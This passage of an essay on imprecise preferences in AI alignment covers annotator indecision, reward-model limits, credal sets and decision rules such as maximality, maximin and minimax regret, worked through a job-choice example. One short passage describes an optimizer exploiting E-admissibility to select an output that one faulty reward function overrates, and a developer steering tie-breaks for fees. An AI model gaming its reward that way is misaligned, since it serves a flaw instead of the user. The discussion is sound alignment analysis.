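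In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) did not use randomization. For each lottery, people marked the guaranteed amounts of money at which they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. They also marked the exact amount at which they would switch, and only this switching point affected their pay. Averaged across lotteries, 87% of the 79 people in the analysis reported a range where they weren't sure. For a lottery with a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17, this range was £3.73 wide on average.

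The interval widths do not fit a fixed threshold. Cubitt and colleagues kept a lottery's average payoff the same and increased the gap between its two prizes from £4 to £24. The average interval grew from £1.00 to £6.55, staying at about a quarter of the gap. At least for money, this favors interval orders, which allow the threshold to vary, over semiorders.

Some of these results could be noise, since people often choose differently when they face the same risky problem again (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025). But random slips should be rare when one option is clearly better, and the students who mixed did so in about half of the rows, with numbers that changed in an orderly way down the list. When Cubitt and colleagues repeated 14 of the lotteries, the average interval width changed by only about 0.5 percent. Lotteries with wider intervals also had less stable switching points, so some of the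 apparent noise in ordinary choices may come from people being undecided.

All of these experiments used small sums of money. Chatbot answers differ in many more ways, which gives people more reasons to be undecided between them, but we shouldn't expect the same percentages.

### How a torn person looks in the data

Annotators who compare a language model's answers usually have to pick one. If their only difficulty is that they can't distinguish answers whose values differ by less than some threshold, forcing a choice adds random errors. Benavoli and colleagues compare this threshold rule with a forced chooser whose judgment of each option includes random noise, with a standard deviation equal to the threshold. When two options differ in value by exactly the threshold, this chooser picks the worse one 24% of the time. The better option still wins more often than not, so enough data will reveal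 the right ranking.

Conflict has a different effect. Benavoli and colleagues prove a lemma about a fully rational person with two utility functions who has to choose anyway. Suppose that x is better than y by d₁ under the first function and by d₂ under the second, where a negative number means worse. The person puts a weight w on the first function and picks x if w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂ is positive. Benavoli and colleagues assume that people cannot hold this weight steady, so each comparison gets a fresh w from a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. Its mean is t, and a larger strength s makes w vary less. The weighted sum then has a mean of t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂ and a standard deviation of about τ·|d₁ − d₂|, where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s). When s is large, a normal distribution is a good approximation, which gives

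P(x over y) ≈ Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / [τ·|d₁ − d₂|] )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula also describes a person who chooses noisily using one utility function, the weighted average of the two, except that the noise varies from pair to pair and grows with the gap between d₁ and d₂.

For the person choosing among jobs, let t = 0.5 and s = 25, so that the weight usually falls between 0.3 and 0.7:

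| Pair | Lead under u1 | Lead under u2 | Average lead | Picks for the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90 | −80 | 5 | 62% |
| B over C | −40 | 50 | 5 | 71% |
| A over C | 50 | −30 | 10 | 89% |
| C over D | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 100% |

The first two pairs have the same average lead, but the person is less consistent about A and B because the conflict is greater. C always beats D, since no weight can reverse a comparison on which both functions agree.

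A Bradley–Terry reward model cannot reproduce this table. Matching the first two rows requires a score gap of 0.47 between A and B and 0.90 between B and C. The resulting gap of 1.37 between A and C predicts 80% instead of 89%. Matching the last row requires an infinite gap between C and D, so training will tend to put C further above D than A is above C, even though C's average lead over D is smaller than A's over C. The learned scores therefore exaggerate modest improvements that nobody disputes relative to large differences that involve a sacrifice.

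The lemma depends on the weight varying. Someone who always used the same weight would give consistent answers, and the data would not reveal the conflict. The answers of Agranov and Ortoleva's students suggest that both kinds of people exist. The students also filled in ordinary lists that forced a choice in every row. Of the 51 who switched back and forth in at least one of these lists, 45 had mixed over a range when allowed to. But another 72 had also mixed over a range and never switched back in the forced lists. Seeing all the rows at once makes it easier to be consistent, so separate comparisons might have produced more reversals. Benavoli and colleagues add that other ways of resolving a conflict can make a rational person look noisy.

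The same formula also describes a group of annotators whose weights are fixed but differ from person to person. To tell whether individual annotators are torn or disagree with each other, developers would have to show the same pair to the same person several times.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start" because they force these choices. The lemma shows how forced choices distort the data when annotators are torn, but how much this matters depends on how often that happens.

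### Letting annotators decline to choose

One remedy is to let people report a tie. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold η to the Bradley–Terry model. For answers with scores r₁ and r₂, a person picks the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂ − η), picks the second with probability σ(r₂ − r₁ − η), and otherwise reports a tie. With η = 1, two answers with equal scores tie 46% of the time. If the scores differ by 2, people pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, pick the lower-scoring one 5% of the time, and report a tie 22% of the time. Developers can train a reward model on this formula by maximizing the probability of the recorded choices, including ties.

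Each tie pulls the two scores together, even if the annotator was torn rather than indifferent, which is the problem Eckersley noticed. The model still has only one function and a threshold, so it also cannot reproduce the pattern in which a person would welcome a raise at either job, but the raise would not decide which job they prefer. A separate "cannot compare" button helps only if developers also change what the model learns.

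Benavoli and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated person who has two hidden utility functions and may keep one or both of two options. When one option scores 9.47 and 3.05 on these functions and the other scores 7.25 and 1.79, the person keeps only the first. If the second instead scores 9.10 and 8.88, the person keeps both. They fitted two functions to 100 such choices, requiring that a single kept option be better under both functions and that two kept options each be better under one. The fitted functions ordered the options as the hidden ones did, but the sizes of the differences between options can't be recovered from these choices. The test was easy because the model had the right number of functions from the start and the simulated person made no mistakes.

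*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) trains an image classifier on photographs each labeled by about 50 people. If 60% of them say "cat", the usual training target is either "cat" or the exact shares for every label. Wang and Chau keep only the statement "at least 60% cat", which is satisfied by many probability distributions that together form a credal set. Their network has two output layers, one trained for the worst case in the set and one for the best case, and the distance between their outputs measures uncertainty. The network classified 87.0% of test images correctly, the same as an ensemble of five networks. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 2.9%, compared with 4.3% for the ensemble. A method that needs less computation had a calibration error of 0.9% but was less accurate.

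This way of building the set would not suit comparisons between two answers. If 60% of annotators pick the first answer, "at least 60%" includes everything up to unanimous support but excludes an even split. A label for people who are torn would have to allow probabilities on both sides of 50%.

Cubitt and colleagues' response table suggests a simpler format, in which annotators pick an answer and mark whether they are sure. Developers could still train on the picks. Annotators would have no incentive to mark their doubts honestly, but participants in the lottery experiment had none either, and their intervals still varied in a sensible way. Both people who see no difference and people who are torn would mark "not sure". To tell them apart, developers could take a sample of the pairs marked "not sure", noticeably improve each answer, such as by correcting an error, and ask the four questions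 from the job example.

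## Rules for choosing when the utility functions disagree

A set of utility functions leaves some options unranked, so an assistant that has to act needs a rule for choosing. Decision theorists developed most of the available rules for a related problem, in which a person has one utility function and a set of probabilities. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares the main rules on six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The same definitions also apply to sets of utility functions, although the scale of the functions adds a complication.

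For the person choosing among jobs, let U contain u1, u2 and all their weighted averages w·u1 + (1 − w)·u2, with w between 0 and 1. Adding the averages doesn't change the person's preferences. An option's regret under a function is the best score any available option gets under that function minus the option's own score. A scores best under u1, with 100, and B scores best under u2, with 90.

| Option | u1 | u2 | Lowest | Highest | Average | Regret under u1 | Regret under u2 | Largest regret |
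|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a post abroad | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 55 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| B: part-time work at home | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| C: a hybrid job | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D: a worse hybrid job | 45 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 37.5 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| N: doing nothing | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 58 | 48 | 58 |

Each option's lowest score, highest score and largest regret occur under u1 or u2, so these columns hold for all of U, including the weighted averages.

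### Rules that return a set of permitted options

Interval dominance discards an option y if some option x does better at its worst than y does at its best:

min u(x) > max u(y), taking the minimum and the maximum over all u in U

The best of the lowest scores is N's 42. No option has a highest score below 42, so interval dominance keeps all five.

Maximality discards an option y if some single option x scores at least as high as y under every u in U and higher under at least one. C beats D by 50 to 45 under u1 and by 40 to 30 under u2, so the rule discards D. N and C both stay, because C scores higher under u1 (50 to 42) and N scores higher under u2 (42 to 40). A and B each have the top score under one function, so no option can beat them under both. The maximal options are therefore A, B, C and N.

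E-admissibility permits x only if at least one function in U makes it the best of all the options:

for some u in U, u(x) ≥ u(y) for every available y

To apply it, we can write each score as a function of w, the weight on u1. A scores 10 + 90w, B scores 90 − 80w, C scores 40 + 10w, D scores 30 + 15w, and N always scores 42. A and B tie at w = 8/17 (about 0.47), where both score about 52.35. B scores higher than A at smaller weights and A scores higher than B at larger ones, so the better of the two always scores at least 52.35. C never scores above 50, D never scores above 45, and N stays at 42, so none of them is the best option at any weight, and only A and B are E-admissible.

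Troffaes first removes any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse, then proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maximal option survives interval dominance. Interval dominance requires the least computation of the three rules. For n options, it takes 2n optimizations over the set, whereas maximality takes n² − n. With 1,000 candidate answers, that is 2,000 optimizations instead of 999,000, so Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter.

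### Rules that force one answer

The plain average gives u1 and u2 equal weight and picks A, which scores 55. This choice is sensitive to the weights, because lowering the weight on u1 from 50% to 47% puts B ahead. Troffaes raises the same objection with the coin bets, where the best bet changes when the assumed chance of heads passes 40% and again when it passes two thirds. Someone who knows only that the chance is between 28% and 70% has no reason to pick a particular number in that range.

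Maximin picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 10, 10, 40, 30 and 42, so it picks N, and the assistant does nothing.

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

choose x to minimize the maximum, over u in U, of [best available u − u(x)]

The largest regrets are 80, 90, 50, 60 and 58, so minimax regret picks C. Whichever function is right, C falls short of the best option by at most 50 points.

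Two of these rules can also be combined. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) describes a criterion from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann that adds α times an option's average score to (1 − α) times its lowest score. In the job example, it picks N when α is below 0.4, C when α is between 0.4 and 0.75, and A when α is higher. Jansen and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to applying maximin to a smaller set of weights. With α = 0.6, for example, the set includes only weights on u1 between 0.3 and 0.7.

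### What a permitted set leaves open

Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all permit fewer options as the set of utility functions shrinks, so the number of options they permit reflects how much is settled. Maximin usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance, which Troffaes considers a drawback unless only the worst case matters.

But an assistant with several permitted options still has to take one, and whatever breaks the tie determines which. Suppose that a recruitment agency runs the assistant and earns a fee for every placement abroad. If its developers train the assistant to earn fees within the limits of maximality, it will recommend A to every user with this table without breaking the rule. The tiebreaker can also be unintentional. Any feature that training happens to reward, such as short answers or agreement with the user, can determine which permitted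 option the assistant takes.

An optimizer can also exploit E-admissibility, because an option only has to rank first under one function in U. A is E-admissible even though no option scores lower under u2. In the toy example of overoptimization near the start, a faulty reward function ranked the worst output first. If that function were in U, the worst output would be E-admissible however badly every other member scored it. The more outputs a system searches through, the more likely it is to find one that some member overrates. Maximin would reject that output if any other member scored it low enough.

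Developers could instead choose the tie-breaker themselves. Jansen and colleagues propose measuring the share of the set under which each E-admissible option is best. A is best for weights from 8/17 to 1, which is 53% of the range, and B is best for the other 47%, so A would score slightly higher.

### The scale problem

Rescaling u2 or adding a constant to it leaves the person's preferences as they were, but some of the rules then give different answers:

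| Rule | Original scores | u2 doubled | 10 added to u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | A, B, C, D, N | A, B, C, D, N | A, B, C, N |
| Maximality | A, B, C, N | A, B, C, N | A, B, C, N |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Plain average | A | B | A |
| Minimax regret | C | B | C |
| Maximin | N | C | C |

Doubling u2 raises B's average to 95, ahead of 65 for C and 60 for A. The largest regrets become 160 for A, 90 for B, 100 for C, 120 for D and 96 for N, so the minimax regret choice changes to B. The lowest scores become 20 for A, 10 for B, 50 for C, 45 for D and 42 for N, so the maximin choice changes to C.

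Doubling u2 doesn't affect maximality, which never compares a score from u1 with a score from u2. It doesn't affect E-admissibility either, because it only changes which weight makes an option best. The 53% and 47% in the tie-breaker do change, to 36% and 64%. The average and minimax regret both require the two functions to share a unit. Maximin also requires a shared zero, because it depends on whether 40 points of u2 are fewer than 42 points of u1. Interval dominance compares scores across the two functions in the same way, but no rescaling can make it discard an option that maximality keeps.

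Adding 100 to u2 gives every option its lowest score under u1, so maximin then depends only on u1 and picks A. Puppe and Schlag (2006) study a similar effect for payoffs that depend on an unknown state of the world. Milnor (1951) used axioms to study such rules in *Games Against Nature*, and Puppe and Schlag show that his axioms single out maximin only if the payoff ranges in different states overlap. If payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, the axioms also allow a rule that ignores those states.

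Most classic arguments about these rules avoid this problem because they assume one utility function and many probabilities. Troffaes, for instance, measures every payoff on "a fixed state-independent utility scale". A developer with a set of utility functions has to supply the scale. One way is to give a benchmark, such as a particular raise, the same number of points under every function. But that amounts to deciding how much career counts against family, which the person hasn't settled.

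Another way is to rescale each function so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 100. A and B then tie on the average, and C wins under both maximin and minimax regret. But the scale then depends on which options are available, so adding a terrible option that nobody would take can change the choice among the others.

### Choosing by lottery

If the assistant takes A with probability 8/17 and B otherwise, the expected score is about 52 under both u1 (10 + 90 × 8/17) and u2 (90 − 80 × 8/17). Like the even coin flip in the earlier example, this lottery scores higher than C (50 and 40) under every function in U. It also scores higher than N (42 and 42).

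C and N stop being maximal once lotteries are available. Jansen and colleagues cite the statistician Peter Walley's proof that, in general, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same choices when every lottery over the options is itself an option. One half of the result follows from the fact that an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If x is best under some function, no lottery over other options can have a higher expected score under that function, so x remains maximal.

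The rules that force a single answer also select lotteries when these are available. Under maximin, the best lottery chooses A with probability 8/17, which raises the guaranteed expected score from 42 to 52. Under minimax regret, the best lottery chooses A with probability 9/17, which lowers the largest expected regret from 50 to 42. The scale of the utility functions still matters, since doubling u2 raises the probability of A under maximin from 47% to 68%.

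These calculations use expected scores before the draw, and it isn't obvious that they should. After the draw, the person has either A or B, the two options with the lowest score in the table. A maximin assistant that drew A would compare A's 10 with N's 42 and prefer to do nothing, so it benefits from the lottery only if it commits to the result.

Under the theory of incomplete preferences, one person who is torn prefers the lottery to C if their preferences satisfy the independence axiom. An assistant that recommended C because of what might happen after the draw would be overriding that preference. If someone would rather have the hybrid job than gamble, this U does not represent their preferences.

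The case is harder when u1 and u2 belong to two spouses. Each can expect a score of 52 before the draw, but one of them ends up with a 10, and an equal chance beforehand may not make up for such an unequal result. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, treats a coin toss as an ordinary compromise between two walkers who disagree about which fork leads home, but those walkers both want to get home and will both be pleased if the coin picks the right road.

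Lotteries may also be unavailable. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, considers choices in which every mixture is available "the exception rather than the rule", and adds that if mixtures were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. A language model is closer to the exception, since its policy already assigns a probability to each answer. But the person who asked for career advice may not want the assistant to choose its answer at random.

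### Must a choice be best under some weighting?

The philosopher Isaac Levi argues that people should choose only E-admissible options. In his example, a person can take one of two bets on an event of entirely unknown probability, or refuse both. One bet pays $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Whatever the probability is, at least one bet has an expected value of $5 or more, so refusing is never best. If a winner instead gets $45 and a loser pays $55, refusing is best when the probability is near one half, because both bets then lose money on average.

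E-admissibility forbids refusing in the first case and permits it in the second. Maximality permits it in both, because refusing is better than each bet at some probabilities and worse at others. Levi objects that maximality ignores the information that distinguishes good bets from bad ones. Anyone who thinks there is one correct probability, even an unknown one, can be sure that refusing is a mistake in the first case.

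Walley, whom Levi is answering, accepts maximality as sufficient. One advantage of maximality is that it depends only on pairwise comparisons, so adding an option rules out another only if the new option beats it. E-admissibility depends on the whole menu. In the job example, N is E-admissible when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but not when both are available. Levi accepts this as a consequence of indeterminate values. He holds that choosing an E-admissible option doesn't commit anyone to thinking it the best overall, so a person's choices need not be consistent with a single ranking.

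Levi's argument works well for the bets, but in the job example it forbids both compromises, C and N, and leaves only the two extremes, A and B. Under every weighting, some other option beats C, but that option is sometimes A and sometimes B, and if the assistant guesses wrong between them, the person loses 80 or 90 points instead of 50. If no lottery is available, the person doesn't prefer any other option on the menu to C, so it is hard to see why the assistant should refuse to recommend it. Maximality seems the better rule for deciding what to exclude, as long as the assistant then makes the final choice by a safer method than an arbitrary tie-breaker.

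Levi allows a secondary rule, such as maximin, to choose among the E-admissible options. Here maximin leaves A and B tied, since both have a lowest score of 10. Adding a secondary rule also makes choices depend even more on which options are available. With A, B and N available, the assistant may take A. Without B, both A and N are E-admissible, and maximin picks N. Levi acknowledges this inconsistency and accepts it as a drawback of having no complete ranking. Walley would allow maximin as one of several optional tie-breakers among all the maximal options, which permits N even when B is available.

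### Maximin and evidence

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave maximin its best-known defense. They start from preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous and that never favor an option that is worse in every state. They then add two axioms:

- **Certainty-independence:** mixing two options with the same sure thing, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the person prefers.
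- **Uncertainty aversion:** if someone is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy all of these axioms exactly when the person has one utility function and a closed, convex set of probabilities, and ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the set. Ordinary expected utility requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when both are mixed with any third option, including an uncertain one. They object that this ignores hedging. For example, A and B each have a lowest score of 10, but an even lottery between them has a lowest expected score of 50, because each does well where the other does badly.

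The theorem doesn't directly justify applying maximin to U. It assumes complete preferences, whereas U is a set because the person's preferences are incomplete. An assistant that uses maximin ranks N strictly above A, although the person does not. The theorem also uses a single utility function, so it doesn't cover how to put several functions on a common scale.

The more serious objection in practice is that maximin can lead people to disregard evidence. Savage's example is a person with a ladder that might be defective. Replacing it loses 1 unit of utility whether or not it is defective. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. Suppose the person can run a free but imperfect test. Any plan that uses the ladder after a good test result has some chance of an accident if the ladder is defective, so its worst case is below −1. Under maximin, the person should therefore replace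 the ladder whatever the test result.

In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski finds the same pattern in medicine. A planner knows the success rate of the standard treatment and can run a trial of a new one. If the new treatment might be worse, any rule that sometimes adopts it has a worst case below the standard success rate. So maximin keeps the standard treatment even if every patient in the trial recovers. When the new treatment's success rate could be anything, minimax regret comes close to adopting the new treatment if its success rate in the trial is higher than the standard rate.

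An assistant that uses maximin can still act on evidence. In the job example, if it could ask a question and learn whether u1 or u2 was right, it would plan to take A or B accordingly, with a lowest score of 90. But if U also contains a function under which every job scores less than N's 42, maximin chooses N whenever the answer might be misleading, so one such function can keep the assistant inactive permanently.

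Levi reports another of Walley's worries. Someone who follows maximin and is offered the two $55 bets on separate occasions will refuse both and earn nothing, although taking both would have guaranteed a gain of $10. Levi replies that a person who expects both bets should evaluate them together, and that a person who doesn't expect the second has nothing to worry about. This reply is less reassuring for an assistant that makes thousands of choices in separate conversations, each without considering the others.

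### Regret and irrelevant options

Savage, who called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951, proposed minimax regret as a replacement. His modest defense of it applies when the smallest achievable maximum regret is low. A person can then tell any critic that the choice cannot turn out to be a serious mistake, and the critic can't say the same of another option. Savage thought the regret was often low in statistics, because easily obtained observations reduce it. In the job example, the smallest achievable maximum regret is 50 out of a possible 90, so the defense is weak unless the assistant can first learn more.

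The best-known objection comes from the statistician Herman Chernoff. Suppose we add a sixth option, F, giving up paid work altogether, which scores 0 under u1 and 100 under u2. The best score under u2 rises from 90 to 100, so the other options' regrets under u2 grow by 10. C's largest regret rises to 60. N's stays at 58, because its regret under u2 only rises from 48 to 58. F's largest regret is 100. Minimax regret therefore switches from C to N because of an option that it doesn't choose. Savage compares this to a shopper who had chosen chicken but buys duck on learning that the butcher also sells geese.

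Savage accepts that the rule cannot identify the best option, and recommends it only as a rule of thumb. He finds the switch more natural in a group. A banquet committee that was about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after learning that goose is available, since the news changes what some members feel they are giving up. The objection is therefore stronger when U describes one person than when its functions belong to different people. The switch also lets whoever writes the menu steer the assistant by adding options that it will never take.

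Minimax regret can also sacrifice a lot to reduce the largest regret slightly. A job that scored 49 under u1 and 90 under u2 would have regrets of 51 and 0. The rule would still pick C, whose regrets are 50 and 50, giving up 50 points under u2 to gain one under u1. Savage discusses a similar case in statistics, where the minimax estimate of a proportion is slightly better than the usual one near 50% and worse almost everywhere else.

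Minimax regret also ignores how plausible each function is. Savage imagines being offered an even-money bet in the 1950s that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. The possible regret is the same on either side of the bet, so following the rule means tossing a coin, although almost anyone would have bet against obsolescence. Maximin ignores plausibility too. Under either rule, a far-fetched reward function counts as much as a likely one, so the choice can depend on which functions the developer includes in the set.

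When the members of U are people, Savage calls the group version of minimax regret "flagrantly undemocratic", because the number of people who hold an opinion makes no difference. If 999 labelers agree and one doesn't, the dissenter's regret counts as much as the regret shared by the other 999. The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their views to pull the compromise toward them. Minimizing the average regret would take into account how many people hold each view, but it picks the same option as maximizing the average score, because each person's best available score doesn't depend on the group's choice. In his 1971 preface to the revised edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

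## Credal sets and imprecise probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret give a far-fetched utility function as much influence as a likely one. Attaching a probability to each function would fix this, but a developer seldom has grounds for saying that u1 is right with probability 0.5 rather than 0.4. A credal set avoids this false precision by representing imprecise belief as a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex.

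### Lower and upper expectations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses an example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, and the probability of drawing blue is anything from 0 to 2/3. For a bet f and a credal set P, the lower and upper expectations are

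lower E[f] = min E_p[f] and upper E[f] = max E_p[f], taken over all p in P

Suppose a bet pays €30 for red, €60 for blue and nothing for yellow. Its expected payoff is €10 if no marbles are blue and €50 if 60 are, so these are its lower and upper expectations.

The mixes in between don't need to be checked, because each corresponds to a weighted average of the two extreme distributions, and its expected payoff is the same weighted average of €10 and €50. In general, the extreme points of a credal set are the members that are not averages of other members. With finitely many outcomes, every member of a closed convex set is a weighted average of extreme points, so its expected payoff lies between the lowest and highest expected payoffs at those points. The calculation is easy for a set whose sides are all flat, because it has finitely many extreme points, but a set with a curved boundary has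 infinitely many.

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Comparing the bets by their lower expectations does fit both choices. With a prize of €1, these are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". The value for "blue or yellow" is 2/3 because the probabilities of blue and yellow add up to 2/3 in every distribution in the set. Separate ranges for blue and for yellow would lose that information.

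Making a set convex never changes a lower or upper expectation, but it can add beliefs that nobody holds. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, events X and Y are independent under two distributions, one giving each event a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3. The average of the two distributions gives each event a probability of 1/2, but it gives both together 5/18 rather than the 1/4 that independence requires.

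### Levi, Walley and Bewley

Levi, who named credal sets, thought that someone could examine the evidence carefully and conclude that it doesn't justify any exact probability. A range of probabilities then describes the person's belief accurately, and better introspection wouldn't shrink it. If people offered Ellsberg's bets had an exact probability in mind that they couldn't access, some member of the set would justify both of their choices, but none does. Levi wanted the sets to be convex because somebody torn between two distributions should not rule out a compromise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi's reasons for counting only weighted averages as compromises are not very clear.

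Walley interpreted the lower expectation as the highest price at which a person is sure they would buy the bet, and the upper expectation as the lowest price at which they are sure they would sell it. For the €10 to €50 bet, the person is not committed to either buying or selling at €30. Walley also thought that most credal sets describe a person's beliefs incompletely, so a wide range may only mean that the person has not been asked enough questions.

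The economist Truman Bewley used credal sets to explain inaction. In his model, a person prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set, and gives up the status quo only for an option they prefer to it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* combines this unanimity rule with Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin, using one set of probabilities and one utility function for both. Unanimity determines which choices are "objectively" rational, while maximin ranks all the options and determines which choices are "subjectively" rational, in the sense that nobody can convince the person that the choice is wrong.

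### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

In the urn example, people know what the prizes are worth to them and are unsure only about the marbles. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls this "indecisiveness in beliefs" and represents it with many probabilities and one utility function. "Indecisiveness in tastes" is represented with one probability and many utility functions. Someone who wants only the highest income but can't tell whether a start-up will survive is undecided in beliefs, while someone who knows exactly what each job would bring but is torn between career and family is undecided in tastes.

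A credal set over utility functions treats the right utility function as another unknown fact. That makes sense when the person has a definite ranking and the assistant doesn't know it. If the person is torn, say between career and family, there is no such fact, and a number like 0.4 can only represent a possible trade-off between the two. The arithmetic is the same, but calling the number a probability would be misleading.

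Beliefs and values can also be unsettled together. In 1995, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane represented incomplete preferences by sets of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function. These sets need not be convex, because averaging two pairs can reverse a preference that both share. Suppose a couple is considering a house near a planned railway station. One partner is 90% sure that the station will open and values the house at +1 if it does and −5 if it doesn't, for an expected value of +0.4. The other is 90% sure that it won't open, wants quiet, and values the house at −5 with the station and +1 without, which also gives +0.4. If staying put is worth 0, both prefer to move. Averaging their probabilities and utilities gives the station a 50% chance of opening and the house a value of −2 either way, so staying is better. Averaging could not reverse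 their shared preference if they had the same probabilities or the same utilities, because expected utility is linear in each separately.

### How the width of the range controls caution

In the job example, let w be the probability that u1 is right. The table shows each option's lowest expected score for three ranges of w:

| Range of w | A | B | C | D | N | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
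| 0 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 42 | N: doing nothing |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 37 | 42 | 43 | 34.5 | 42 | C: a hybrid job |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 50.5 | 46 | 44.5 | 36.75 | 42 | A: a post abroad |

For ranges centered on 0.5, maximin picks A up to a width of 0.25, C from there up to a width of 0.6, and N beyond that. The Hodges–Lehmann criterion produced the same switches earlier. Whoever sets the width therefore determines how cautious the assistant is. The location of the range also matters. For the range from 0.4 to 0.5, maximin picks B.

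Bewley's rule, with N as the status quo, gives similar results. When w can be anything, no job beats N under every probability, so the assistant does nothing. When w is between 0.3 and 0.6, only C beats N under every probability. When w is between 0.45 and 0.55, A, B and C all do, and unanimity doesn't settle the choice between A and B. E-admissibility still rules out C and N, whatever the range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, note that maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reduce to maximizing expected utility when the set has a single member.

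Probabilities don't solve the scale problem. If we double u2 and w ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, maximin picks B instead of A, because B's lowest expected score is 86.5 and A's is 56.

### Updating, and evidence that widens the range

The standard way to learn with a credal set is to update each member separately by Bayes' rule and take the results as the new set. Suppose that w lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and the assistant asks whether the person would move for a promotion. If people for whom u1 is right say yes 80% of the time, and those for whom u2 is right say yes 20% of the time, a yes multiplies the odds on u1 by four. The range for w becomes 0.63 to 0.86. A's lowest expected score rises from 37 to 67, and maximin switches from C to A.

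Updating never changes a range from 0 to 1, because Bayes' rule leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and the probabilities in between still fill the interval. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Because of it, maximin keeps picking N however many questions the person answers. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that evidence can shift a set that starts from near-ignorance. If w starts between 0.01 and 0.99, three independent yes answers are enough for maximin to pick A. If it starts between 0.0001 and 0.9999, it takes seven. Either starting range is hard to justify.

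Evidence can also widen a range, an effect called dilation. Suppose w is exactly 0.5, so the assistant favors A, with an expected score of 55. It then finds an old form on which the person ticked box 1 to say whether they put career or family first, but the box labels are missing. Let x, the probability that box 1 meant career, be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The person ticks box 1 either because they put career first and box 1 meant career (probability 0.5x), or because they put family first and box 1 meant family (probability 0.5(1 − x)). These add up to 0.5, so the updated probability of u1 is 0.5x/0.5 = x. The range for w therefore widens from exactly 0.5 to 0.1–0.9.

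The lowest expected scores are now 19 for A, 18 for B, 41 for C, 31.5 for D and 42 for N, so maximin picks N. If the person had ticked box 2, the updated probability would be 1 − x, which has the same range, so maximin would again pick N. Judged by its initial beliefs, the assistant would do better not to look at the form. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

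The form example is a variant of a coin puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, who thinks dilation shows a flaw in imprecise beliefs. White argues that if people know their range will be 0.1–0.9 tomorrow whatever they learn, they should have that range today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies. One is that for each distribution in the set, the average of the possible updated probabilities is still the starting 0.5. Another is that the tick is irrelevant only if x is exactly 0.5. A third is that if a group of people each had their own exact value for x, their opinions would spread out in the same way without anyone reasoning badly.

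These replies make the widened beliefs look reasonable, but the assistant still does nothing because of a form it can't interpret. It could avoid this by choosing a plan before it looks at the form. The plan "Take A whatever the form shows" has an expected score of 55 for every x. No plan can guarantee more, because when x is 0.5 the tick provides no information and the best available expected score is 55. The assistant goes wrong only by applying maximin again after it sees the tick.

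### Infra-Bayesianism and its offset term

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators introduced in 2020, has an update rule that keeps such plans consistent. They originally developed the theory because the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require one of the learner's hypotheses to be exactly true, which is implausible when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of environments that leaves some features open. The agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and otherwise plans against the worst case, picking the policy with the highest lower expectation.

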